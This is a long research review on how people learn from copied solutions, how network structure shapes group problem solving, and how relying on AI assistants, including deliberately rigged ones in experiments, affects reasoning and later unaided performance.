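People can therefore learn from copied answers when a problem is too hard to start on alone and the answers reveal a pattern that applies to later problems. If people can find enough answers by themselves, copying adds little and may lead them to think less. If the answers reveal no pattern, seeing more of them won't help either. Derex and Boyd varied the difficulty of the rule, but every version of their task had a pattern to find, so the evidence that a pattern is necessary is less direct and comes from comparisons with other experiments.

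In *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Perez and Derex (2026) asked 400 people to assign eight guests to eight rooms without knowing the guests' preferences. Participants formed chains of three generations. In some chains they passed on a complete arrangement, and in others a rule of thumb about which two guests should be neighbours. Both kinds of help raised scores, but correct rules of thumb became more common over the generations only in the chains that passed on rules of thumb. An arrangement gave people a good starting point without showing them which of its features mattered. Perez and Derex had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs repeating.

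People can also learn from reading an answer written by an AI system. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught people five principles of professional writing and then had them practise on a badly written cover letter. In one experiment with 2,003 participants, some only read an AI tool's rewrite of the letter. They practised for about three minutes less than people who rewrote the letter alone, but afterwards they wrote better letters without help, by 0.37 standard deviations, and they still had an advantage a day later. They did about as well as people who had practised with the tool.

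A good letter shows what a principle such as "less is more" looks like in practice. These readers had just learned the principles, so unlike the box-openers, they didn't have to discover the rule. Lira and colleagues doubt that the result would carry over easily to mathematics or programming, where the final answer often doesn't reveal how someone reached it.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 participants to put six objects in order according to a set of constraints. There was also a pattern to find, because markings on some objects showed their positions in puzzle after puzzle. Some participants could pay a small price to have a simulated assistant, which was always right, reveal where one object belonged. Everyone saw the full solution after each puzzle, so the assistant gave its users no extra examples to learn from.

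After the assistant was removed, people who had been able to use it easily had improved by 1.32 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.95 for those who never had it. That difference may be due to chance. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, but they chose how long to wait, so waiting may not have caused the improvement.

### What remains untested

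Derex and Boyd suggest that people would learn best by combining a few useful solutions with their own search. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they did not randomly assign people to receive solutions occasionally or constantly. That depended on how quickly a partner found the rule. Research on teaching offers some support. *Developing Problem-Solving Expertise for Word Problems* reports that students may look at worked examples without following the steps, and that they learned less from six examples followed by six problems than from alternating one example with one problem. With AI assistants, the corresponding choice is between hints and full answers. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports that people who had sought answers did worse once the assistant was gone.

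All the solutions that group members saw were correct. An assistant that is sometimes wrong would add false examples, and a few could hide a pattern that takes seven correct examples to notice. The errors might also make people check more carefully. The solutions came from partners who were also searching, whereas an assistant could supply them from the first trial, before anyone had looked for the rule. Derex and Boyd see one benefit in copying without understanding, since it keeps a solution in circulation until it reaches someone who can work out why it succeeds. This still depends on that person being curious about a solution that already works.

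The test also came within minutes of the help, so nobody knows whether the group members who learned the rule would have remembered it a week later. Researchers running a longer study would have to choose how to measure understanding, and the choice can change the result. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated an experiment in which chains of people adjust the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster. Two earlier teams had disagreed about whether understanding improves along with the wheels. In the new version, people with faster wheels wrote better explanations but did no better at picking the faster of two wheels in a picture test. Participants had read the previous person's explanation, so some of the better explanations may have been partly copied.

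## Dense networks gather more facts and produce fewer theories

The reasoning puzzles and the lock boxes put everything a player needed on the screen. In much real work, people first have to collect facts from many places and then decide what they mean. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) measured these two activities separately. In clustered networks, where people's contacts were also in contact with one another, people wasted fewer searches on facts that someone else had already found, but the group as a whole proposed fewer theories.

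### Sixteen people and a planned attack

The researchers adapted a detective game that the US Department of Defense had developed for research on information sharing. Sixteen students had 25 minutes to work out who was planning a fictional terrorist attack, what the target was, and where and when it would happen. Each student started with two clues and could search for more once a minute by typing a keyword. Each problem had 69 to 83 clues, some of them useless or misleading, and answering a single question required two to ten clues.

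Players could send clues to their neighbours in the network, add comments to the clues, and check their neighbours' answers at any time. They earned 15 cents a minute for each of the four questions they currently had right, which gave them a reason to enter a theory as soon as they had one. Nobody told them whether an answer was correct.

Shore and colleagues compared four networks. In the "caveman" network, players formed four groups of four. Everyone in a group was connected to everyone else in it, and a few ties joined the groups. The hierarchy had similar groups in a more centralised arrangement. The researchers made the "rewired caveman" by removing some ties from the caveman network and adding shortcuts across it. In the ring, each player had only two neighbours, who were not connected to each other. The analysis covers 51 runs of the game and 352 people, each of whom could play up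 to three times.

| Network | Contacts per person | Steps between the two farthest people | Average clustering | Times players found each fact | Different theories | Group's pay per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveman | 3.5 | 5 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 35 | $3.92 |
| Hierarchy | 3.4 | 5 | 0.73 | 4.1 | 36 | $3.66 |
| Rewired caveman | 3.6 | 3 | 0.30 | 4.2 | 41 | $3.56 |
| Ring | 2.0 | 8 | 0 | 4.8 | 41 | $3.26 |

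(The last three columns are estimates from Shore and colleagues' models, for groups playing for the first time with the same set of clues.)

### Less duplicate searching

Players in the caveman network found about as many facts by searching as players in the rewired network, but fewer of their finds were repeats. Boston University's *Collaboration Has Its Limits*, an interview with Shore, reports a five per cent gain in efficiency, which matches the difference between these two networks. Ring players found each fact 19 per cent more often than caveman players.

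The caveman groups mainly saved effort rather than finding more facts. If we divide the total number of finds by the average number of times players found each fact, we get about 67 different facts for a caveman group and 65 or 66 for a group in any of the other networks. There were at most 83 facts to find, so every group probably came close to finding them all. In a larger search, the saved effort might have turned up more facts, but this game was too small to show whether it would.

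Clustering prevents repeated searches. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are all in contact, and Ana finds a clue that rules out churches as the target. She sends it to the other two, who can now use their searches to look for the date or the country. If Chloe knew Ben but not Ana, she would depend on Ben to pass the clue on, and might use a search to find it herself.

Shore and colleagues call this coordination, but some of it was automatic. The search tool never returned a clue that the searcher already had, so once Ana had shared hers, Ben and Chloe could not find it again. In the caveman network, an average of four people found each fact. This would happen if one member of each of the four groups found the fact and shared it with the rest, although other patterns could produce the same average.

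### More copied answers

Players could also see each other's conclusions. Suppose Ana enters "embassy" as the target and Chloe, after looking at Ana's answer, enters it too. Ben has the same clues and sees that two neighbours agree, so he enters "embassy" as well and never works out what else the clues might mean. In the Boston University interview, Shore calls this effect "social proof", the feeling that something must be true because everyone thinks so.

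The two networks with little clustering, the ring and the rewired network, produced about six more theories per run than the caveman network, or 17.5 per cent more. People in the rewired network had nearly twice as many contacts as those in the ring, and the farthest two were three steps apart instead of eight. Since these two networks still produced almost the same number of theories, clustering is a better explanation for the caveman network's lower output than the number of contacts or the distance between people.

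The evidence that copying caused the loss is weaker. People in more clustered positions copied their neighbours' answers more often, and when they copied, they were more likely to copy a wrong answer. People with many contacts also copied more but were no more likely to pick up wrong answers. These are correlations between individuals, and several are only just statistically significant. The total amount of copying did not differ reliably between the networks. Answers can also be copied often within a cluster without travelling far, which may be why they spread so weakly in the clustered session of the 2014 experiment.

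The clustered groups earned the most, although only the caveman network's lead over the rewired network and the ring was statistically clear. The game had one correct solution, and the clues were enough to establish it, so most additional theories were wrong. Shore and colleagues accept that variety did not drive earnings in their game, but argue that it could be crucial elsewhere. Their example is market analysts, who can save time by sharing data on growth and unemployment, but who before 2008 also shared the belief that the level of American mortgage debt was sustainable.

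Experience made a larger difference than any of the networks. Groups earned about 30 per cent more in their second run than in their first, and 47 per cent more in their third, so people were learning to play. But the researchers tested people individually only before the game, to measure ability. The results therefore cover the variety and quality of people's work during the task and don't show whether a clustered network left anyone more or less skilled.

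### Seeing other people's work only now and then

Shore and colleagues suggested that people could share raw facts freely but keep their working theories to themselves, or that organisations could use different networks at different stages of a problem. The same three researchers later varied the timing of contact in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018). They asked people to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. This is hard to do through small improvements, because a route can be bad overall even when every minor change makes it longer.

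Participants worked in groups of three and had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds on each map. In some groups, members could see one another's previous routes in every round. In others, they could see them only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and in the rest they never could. In that last condition, the three people worked separately and the researchers pooled their results.

| Sight of others' routes | Trials in which someone found the shortest route | Different routes per group | Average quality of routes |
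|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | Good |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | Good |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | Worse |

Constant contact improved the average because people with poor routes could copy better ones. It also left the group with fewer routes to choose from and made it less likely that anyone would find the best one. Occasional contact gave groups the good average without these drawbacks. On a typical route, the extra distance beyond the shortest possible route was roughly 40 per cent greater for people working alone than for those in the occasional-contact groups.

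The difference between 48.3 and 33.3 per cent is statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the map and people's ability. The difference between 48.3 and 44.1 per cent is not significant, so occasional contact may be no better than isolation for finding the best route, although it does produce a better average result.

Even the person with the best route in the group improved most when they saw the others' routes after a break in contact. They had no better route to copy, but the other two, after searching separately for a few rounds, often had some correct legs that the leader lacked, even if their routes were longer overall. With constant contact, the other two routes were already too similar to the leader's to help much.

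Bernstein and colleagues also looked at rounds in which a player had 22 or 23 of the 25 legs right and nobody in the group had yet found the shortest route. Players in constant contact improved in 3 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9 per cent for players in occasional contact. But players in constant contact were in this position more often, partly because every round a group spends stuck near the solution is counted.

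A second set of trials added a button that let people reload their own best route. The button improved average routes and led people to try 20 to 30 per cent fewer different routes, much as constant contact with others did. Someone found the shortest route in about 39 per cent of trials, regardless of contact. People can evidently settle too early on their own past answers as well as on other people's. An AI assistant that is always open could discourage exploration in a similar way, and might reduce the variety of its users' ideas even if they never see one another's work.

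The review *Collective minds* describes an earlier experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, of the lock-box study, that found a related benefit of partial contact. They asked groups of six to discover a series of virtual chemical compounds, each building on earlier ones. Groups that worked as three pairs and swapped members twice got further than groups in which all six worked together throughout.

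Bernstein and colleagues do not expect breaks to help when a problem is so simple that it needs little exploration, or when similar solutions differ so much in quality that borrowing part of someone else's is useless. Like the earlier study, theirs tested people alone beforehand but not afterwards, so neither measured lasting skill.

### Why studies disagree about well-connected groups

Researchers call a network efficient if information can cross it in few steps. In simulations from 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman found that inefficient networks did better on complex problems in the long run. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported the opposite in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), which describes 256 online experiments with groups of sixteen people.

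In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) showed that either result can occur on the same problem, depending on whom people copy. They used a common model of a problem, a landscape in which each point is a possible solution and its height is the solution's quality. A simple problem has one hill, so anyone who keeps going up reaches the top. A complex problem has many hills, and a climber may get stuck on a low one because every small step from its top leads down.

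In their simulation, 100 searchers each started with a random string of fifteen zeros and ones, which represented a solution. At each step, a searcher looked at the solutions of three contacts and considered either the best performer's solution or the most common one, depending on the rule. If that solution was better than its own, the searcher adopted it. Otherwise, the searcher changed one digit of its own solution at random and kept the change if it helped.

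On the simple problem, every rule eventually led to the top, and copying the best performer was fastest. On the complex problem, copying the best performer gave good early results, but soon almost everyone was on the same hill, which was usually not the highest. Copying the majority was slower but ended higher.

The majority rule works partly because it delays copying. There are 32,768 possible strings, so at the start three contacts will almost never hold the same one. With no majority to follow, searchers explore alone, and they start copying only once several of them have reached the same solution. Searchers who looked at nine contacts instead of three did worse on the complex problem under both rules, because they found something worth copying too soon.

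The effect of the network reverses depending on whom people copy. If they copy the best performer, an inefficient network helps by slowing them down, which leaves time for someone to find a better solution. If they copy the majority, they are already slow to agree, and an efficient network helps good solutions to spread. Across the ten networks that Barkoczi and Galesic simulated, the longest path in the network had a correlation with performance of +0.83 when people copied the best performer and −0.77 when they copied the majority.

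Lazer and Friedman's simulated searchers copied the best performer, which fits Barkoczi and Galesic's account. Mason and Watts's participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution when two or three of their neighbours had it, which looks more like following the majority, though Barkoczi and Galesic acknowledge that nobody knows exactly what rule those participants used. A later experiment with people supports the other half of their account. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* reports on 16 data-science competitions in which participants adopted only solutions better than their own. Groups with inefficient networks won every time, on both their best and their average solutions.

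The human evidence for efficient networks is also less certain than it appears. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalysed 232 of Mason and Watts's games, in which players searched a map for high payoffs of up to 100 points. Payoffs were about 4.7 points lower for each additional step in a network's average path length. The p value is .010 if every game counts separately but .082 if the comparison is between the averages of the eight networks, which is arguably fairer because there were only eight path lengths. Networks with longer paths also had more clustering, so the experiment can't show which of the two made the difference.

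In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) reconcile the findings differently. They argue that earlier models let people only copy finished solutions, whereas real colleagues also help one another see what to try next. Their simulated searchers have different skills and can either copy a neighbour's solution or ask what promising steps the neighbour sees from the searcher's position. A sparse network did better when searchers mostly copied, and a fully connected one did better when they mostly asked for suggestions.

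On complex problems, the simulated groups that only copied had a better average solution than the same searchers working alone, but their best solution was worse. People in constant contact showed the same trade-off in the route-planning experiment. The benefit of asking neighbours for suggestions depends on their having different skills. If everyone asked the same adviser, a larger network would not bring in more perspectives.

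An experiment by He and colleagues produced an extreme version of this problem. Sixteen copies of one language model played Mason and Watts's game, each choosing its own starting point on a grid, and 7,677 of the 7,680 first choices were the exact centre. The copies therefore had almost nothing to learn from one another in the first round, and the shape of the network made no reliable difference to their scores. When the researchers added one sentence telling the model to choose its first point at random, the average payoff rose by 9.4 points, more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks. With that instruction, groups in efficient networks did reliably better than other groups.

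## Reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong

Unlike a neighbour in a network, an AI assistant answers at once, can explain its answer, is usually right, and gives many people much the same reply. Some of these differences should help people reason, and others probably discourage them from doing so.

Speed seems the most likely to do harm. The students in Oregon had to try each puzzle before they saw anyone else's answer, and the lone players in the lock-box experiment learned from successes that had taken them minutes to reach. Someone with an assistant can skip that effort, which a human helper might not allow. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes a mentor who notices that a student keeps coming back for solutions and stops to talk about the value of persisting. The paper notes that current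 assistants give instant and complete answers every time.

The chains that Claidière and colleagues set up showed that a good written argument can pass on the reasoning behind a puzzle, so an assistant's explanations should help, but it can explain a wrong answer just as fluently. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an adviser, either another participant or the language model GPT-5. The researchers told each adviser which answer to argue for, whether or not it was true. On the last question, human advisers persuaded people 65 per cent of the time when their answer was true and 33 per cent when it was false. For GPT-5 the figures were 78 and 63 per cent. The gap between true and false answers was not reliably smaller for the model, but its false answers persuaded people almost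 twice as often as the human advisers' false answers did. Its messages were also about four times as long.

*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites 2023 results on 150 CRT-type puzzles, where 455 people got 38 per cent right and ChatGPT-4 got 96 per cent. People who copy from a source this accurate will get many more answers right but have little reason to check any of them. By contrast, most first answers on the screen in the 2014 sessions were wrong, so people needed some judgement when copying.

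Because the assistant gives everyone the same reply, right answers spread quickly, but people no longer see the disagreements that would reveal a mistake. Neighbours who enter "24" and "47" for the same puzzle can tell that at least one of them is wrong. If they all copy from one assistant, they will agree whether it is right or wrong.

### Three experiments with a rigged assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do when a normally reliable assistant gives wrong answers. They ran three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. In total, 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers.

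Each person got seven puzzles adapted from the CRT and typed in the answers. People with access to the assistant, a version of ChatGPT, could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, with a short explanation. For a puzzle like the bat and ball, the wrong answer would be the equivalent of 10 cents.

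In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone in a laboratory and 238 had the assistant. Those with the assistant consulted it on 54.4 per cent of the puzzles where it was right and 52.8 per cent of those where it was wrong. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0 per cent when it was right, about 25 points more, and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, about 14 points less (the paper's abstract gives 15). These averages include puzzles on which people never asked the assistant. If they did as well on those as the people working alone, they solved about 92 per cent of the puzzles they asked about when the assistant was right and 19 per cent when it was wrong.

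Having the assistant also raised people's confidence, which averaged 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Confidence did not fall reliably among those who happened to get more wrong answers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a similar pattern for trust when people searched for information with a chatbot. Those who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when its answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

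The second experiment added a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle for 228 of its 485 participants. Everyone could consult the assistant on all but one puzzle, which was placed at random and served as the unaided baseline. The time limit cut accuracy on that puzzle from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. It hardly changed how often people consulted the assistant (53.9 per cent of puzzles without the limit, 49.9 per cent with it) or how often they followed its wrong answers (74.6 per cent without, 72.3 per cent with).

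In the data pooled from all the experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, both when people worked alone and when they had a correct assistant. Shaw and Nave say that a correct assistant buffers the effect of time pressure. This is true in the sense that hurried people who used it at least twice solved 71.3 per cent of the puzzles on which it was right, far more than unhurried people solved unaided.

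The third experiment had 450 participants, recruited online. Some of them earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided puzzle solved | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
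| Right answers followed, if consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers followed, if consulted | 80.0% | 57.7% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected more than twice as many wrong answers, and followed slightly more of the right ones. We can't tell whether the money or the feedback caused this, because everyone got both or neither. People now rated their confidence after every puzzle. It was again higher with the assistant than without it (82.2 against 77.5), and about the same whether the assistant was right or wrong.

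But with the bonus and feedback, the share of puzzles solved rose most on the unaided puzzle. As a result, the harm from a wrong assistant, compared with working alone, grew from about 12 percentage points to about 19, and the benefit of a right one shrank from 26 points to 17. These changes could be chance, since each person had only one unaided puzzle. They make sense, though, because people who try harder have more right answers of their own to lose by copying a wrong one.

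All three experiments measure how much people rely on an assistant while they have one, and none measures their skill afterwards. The second and third experiments included an unaided puzzle, but it came at a random point in the session, often before people received more help. Liu and colleagues tested people after removing the assistant and found that they did worse than people who had never had it.

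### "Cognitive surrender" and a third system of thought

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on their own intuition or deliberation. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps control of the reasoning.

The term is part of a larger theory. Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate and is what the CRT is meant to detect. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, "artificial cognition" outside the brain. In their scheme, a person who offloads still uses System 2, with System 3 as support, while a person who surrenders glances at the problem and accepts System 3's answer without deliberating.

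The two-system view was already in dispute. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that some of its critical assumptions are poorly conceived, and Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, argue that the two systems do not exist. The experimental results don't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because anyone who often takes advice will be right more often when the advice is right.

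The evidence for surrender is less direct than the name suggests, because Shaw and Nave inferred it from people's answers. They looked at the puzzles on which people consulted the assistant and it was wrong. They counted it as surrender if someone gave the assistant's answer, and as offloading if someone rejected that answer and got the puzzle right. Across the experiments, 73.2 per cent of cases were surrender and 19.7 per cent were offloading. In the remaining 7.1 per cent, people rejected the assistant's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

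This scoring treats someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation the same as someone who thought the explanation through and found it convincing. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* makes a related distinction between trusting a tool's accuracy and handing over control of one's thinking. A user can trust an assistant highly and still check its work, or distrust it and defer to it out of habit, and a wrong final answer doesn't show which happened.

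Some people may also have given the assistant's wrong answer because they had already thought of it themselves. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the answer that the puzzle was designed to tempt people into. Someone who had thought of 10 cents before reading the assistant's argument for it counts as having surrendered, even though the assistant didn't change their answer. The first experiment allows a rough estimate of how often this happened. Out of 100 people who consulted a wrong assistant, about 80 followed it and 81 ended up wrong. If they were as good at the puzzles as the people working alone, about 54 would have been wrong without it. The assistant would then have misled about 27 of the 100, which is a serious effect but only about a third of the number who followed it.

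### When following the assistant makes sense

Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites Zagzebski's philosophical account, in which a rational person may treat someone as an authority if that person is more likely to reach an accurate conclusion. A participant who knew that ChatGPT gets nearly all such puzzles right, and who would have solved fewer than half alone, had good reason to defer. But the experimenters had made the assistant wrong half the time without telling the participants.

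Even this degraded assistant did little harm on average. Across all the puzzles combined, both those it got right and those it got wrong, people did slightly better with it than without it in four of the five conditions.

| Experiment | Solved alone | Solved with the assistant available |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 51.3% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 38.9% |
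| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

(The 51.3 per cent is the average of the results with a right and a wrong assistant.)

A person who followed the assistant every time would have scored about 50 per cent, no worse than the average person working alone without a bonus. Blind copying was therefore reasonable for many participants, even with the assistant at its worst, but a poor choice for those who would have solved most of the puzzles themselves. Nearly everyone could have done better by checking the assistant's answers, because on a puzzle like the bat and ball, a single addition shows that 10 cents is wrong.

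Jones and colleagues tested how people respond when they can find out whether the assistant was right. In one experiment, students had four conversations with an assistant that always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In a fifth conversation, it argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of. Students who were told the correct answer after each conversation gave in 67 per cent of the time if the assistant had been reliable and 21 per cent if it had been unreliable. Among students who were not told, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

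People can evidently become more sceptical when they learn that an assistant has been wrong, but these students did not learn to trust it less from its arguments alone. This fits the view that people defer because they believe the assistant is accurate. It is still worrying, because outside an experiment people often ask about things they cannot check. Feedback did not always make people sceptical enough, either. In an earlier experiment by the same team, on questions people had felt unsure about, an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four still persuaded 61 per cent of them. The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary assistant might have persuaded fewer people.

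The feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment had a similar purpose. They reasoned that if people defer because they think the assistant is accurate, seeing it fail should make them defer less. It did, although Shaw and Nave stress that much of the deference remained. But participants had the assistant for only six puzzles, and it was wrong on about three. Even someone who consulted it every time would have seen only those mistakes, the last perhaps too late to matter, and that is very little evidence for abandoning a tool that works well elsewhere.

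No other team appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments. The closest follow-up is Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro's *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong and always let people decline to answer, an option that Shaw and Nave had not studied.

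In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6 per cent. In a later experiment, with no money at stake, access to the model raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with access asked for advice somewhat less often and got 17 per cent right, compared with 33 per cent for people without AI.

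Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know", because the advice was usually wrong. This would follow if people had known the advice was bad, but someone used to getting good answers on other subjects had no obvious reason to expect bad ones about films. The experiments do suggest that people extend their trust in an assistant from subjects where it is reliable to subjects where it isn't.

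People do not always defer to AI, however. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that doctors frequently dismiss correct diagnostic suggestions from AI in favour of their own first impressions. Doctors usually have a trained opinion to rely on, unlike most people facing a trick puzzle or a question about a film.

### One wrong answer, 800 identical errors

Suppose 1,000 people ask the same assistant the same question and it gives them all the same wrong answer. If 80 per cent follow it, close to the 79.8 per cent in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 800 people make the same error. At Shaw and Nave's pooled rate, about 730 people would make it, and at the rate with the bonus and feedback, about 580 would.

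On trick puzzles, many of these people would have made the same error without the assistant. In the 2023 results, 55 per cent of people's answers were the tempting wrong one, so 1,000 people working alone might make 550 identical errors. The assistant would add another 250, for a total of 800. On a question with no tempting wrong answer, people working alone would make many different mistakes, so the assistant would cause nearly all of the 800 identical errors.

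A shared source does not necessarily increase the total number of errors. Suppose that any adviser, human or AI, is wrong on one question in ten, that 80 per cent of people follow the advice, and that the rest find the right answer themselves. If 1,000 people each ask a different adviser, and the advisers make their mistakes independently, about 80 people will be wrong on each question. If all 1,000 ask one assistant, everyone will be right on nine questions out of ten, and 800 will be wrong on the tenth. The average is 80 errors per question in both cases.

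A majority vote would almost always give the right answer if people had separate advisers, and anyone who was wrong could find out by asking a few friends. With the shared assistant, the majority would be wrong on one question in ten, and most friends would confirm the mistake. Using several assistants would restore some of this protection, provided they make mistakes on different questions.

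## How people perform after the AI assistant is taken away

To find out what people can do alone after using an assistant, researchers have to remove it and compare its former users with people who never had it.

A former user may do worse without the assistant for at least three reasons. Suppose a woman can't work out 3/4 ÷ 1/2 after an hour with an assistant. She may never have learned to divide fractions, because the assistant did it each time she would have practised. She may have known how last year and forgotten through disuse. Or she may still know how but be less willing to try, now that she can't get answers in seconds. Her score would be the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart a researcher needs to know what she could do before she had the assistant and how hard she is trying now.

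### Fractions and reading without the assistant

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. Two experiments used fraction problems and the third used reading comprehension. Some participants practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar and the others practised alone. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. After practice, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

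| | Solved, after practising with AI | Solved, after practising alone | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, after practising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

(Skipped problems count as unsolved. The difference in skipping in experiment 2 could easily be chance.)

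The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large because of whom the researchers excluded. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. A person who couldn't do fractions would usually fail the practice requirement when working alone, but could meet it by copying from the assistant. The researchers therefore dropped 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so they compared the better controls with nearly everyone who had the assistant. The skipping rates have the same problem, because controls who skipped most of the practice were removed, while equally bored people with the assistant could copy a few answers and stay in.

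These exclusions could explain the whole gap if none of the excluded people would have solved any of the three test problems, because including them would then bring both groups to about 55 per cent. Some of them would surely have solved one or two, so the true gap was probably between zero and 17 points.

Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in their second experiment. Everyone first did three easy fraction problems alone, and the researchers used only those and an attention check to decide whom to exclude. This removed about 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the controls. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points but was still unlikely to be due to chance (p = .019). The gap was about the same among people who had solved all three easy problems, at 78 against 85 per cent.

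The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI assistant, so that both groups lost something. But losing solutions you have already seen is less disappointing than losing an assistant that does the work for you, so some of the six points may be due to annoyance.

In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice. Most of the control group had tried to solve it themselves a few minutes earlier, while many in the AI group had probably just read the AI's answer. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect memory of that problem rather than skill with fractions.

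In the third experiment, participants read two short texts and chose how the second text's author would respond to the first. The gap between the groups was 13 points. Here the controls' sidebar gave general advice that the AI group never saw, such as eliminating wrong options, and this may have helped the controls a little. Still, a similar result on such a different task makes it less likely that the effect is specific to arithmetic.

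### Less able or less willing?

Skipping must depend partly on ability, since someone who has no idea how to divide fractions has a good reason to skip, although Liu and colleagues treat it as a measure of persistence that does not depend on ability. In the three experiments, people who had used the assistant solved about 71, 79 and 83 per cent of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83, 83 and 90 per cent for the controls, so they did worse even when they didn't skip. If they had skipped as rarely as the controls and solved the extra problems at their usual rate, the gap in problems solved would have shrunk by roughly two fifths in each experiment.

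People can also attempt a question without trying hard, especially when there is no penalty for a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave found that a bonus combined with feedback greatly improved people's unaided answers. Paying for correct answers in the final phase here would show how much of the remaining gap is due to effort.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After a run of instant answers, a problem that takes two minutes feels slow, and people who haven't struggled through problems alone don't find out that they can. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test either.

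The experiments provide little evidence about whether people lost skill. People who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the final test than on the pretest, which Liu and colleagues describe as a decline. But all three pretest problems took one step, while two of the three final problems took more, so someone whose ability had not changed would probably score lower. The control group stayed level on this harder test, perhaps because they had practised in between. Missed practice seems a more natural explanation for the lower scores than forgetting how to do fractions within 15 minutes.

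### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant.

| Main use of the assistant | People | Solved unaided | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% |

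People chose for themselves whether to ask for hints or answers, so the comparison doesn't establish that hints are harmless and answers are not. Those who asked for hints may have been more interested in fractions, or in less of a hurry, and would then have done better on the test whatever the assistant did. The groups had similar pretest scores, but three easy problems measure ability only coarsely and interest hardly at all. The groups are also based on what people reported after the test, when some of them knew it had gone badly.

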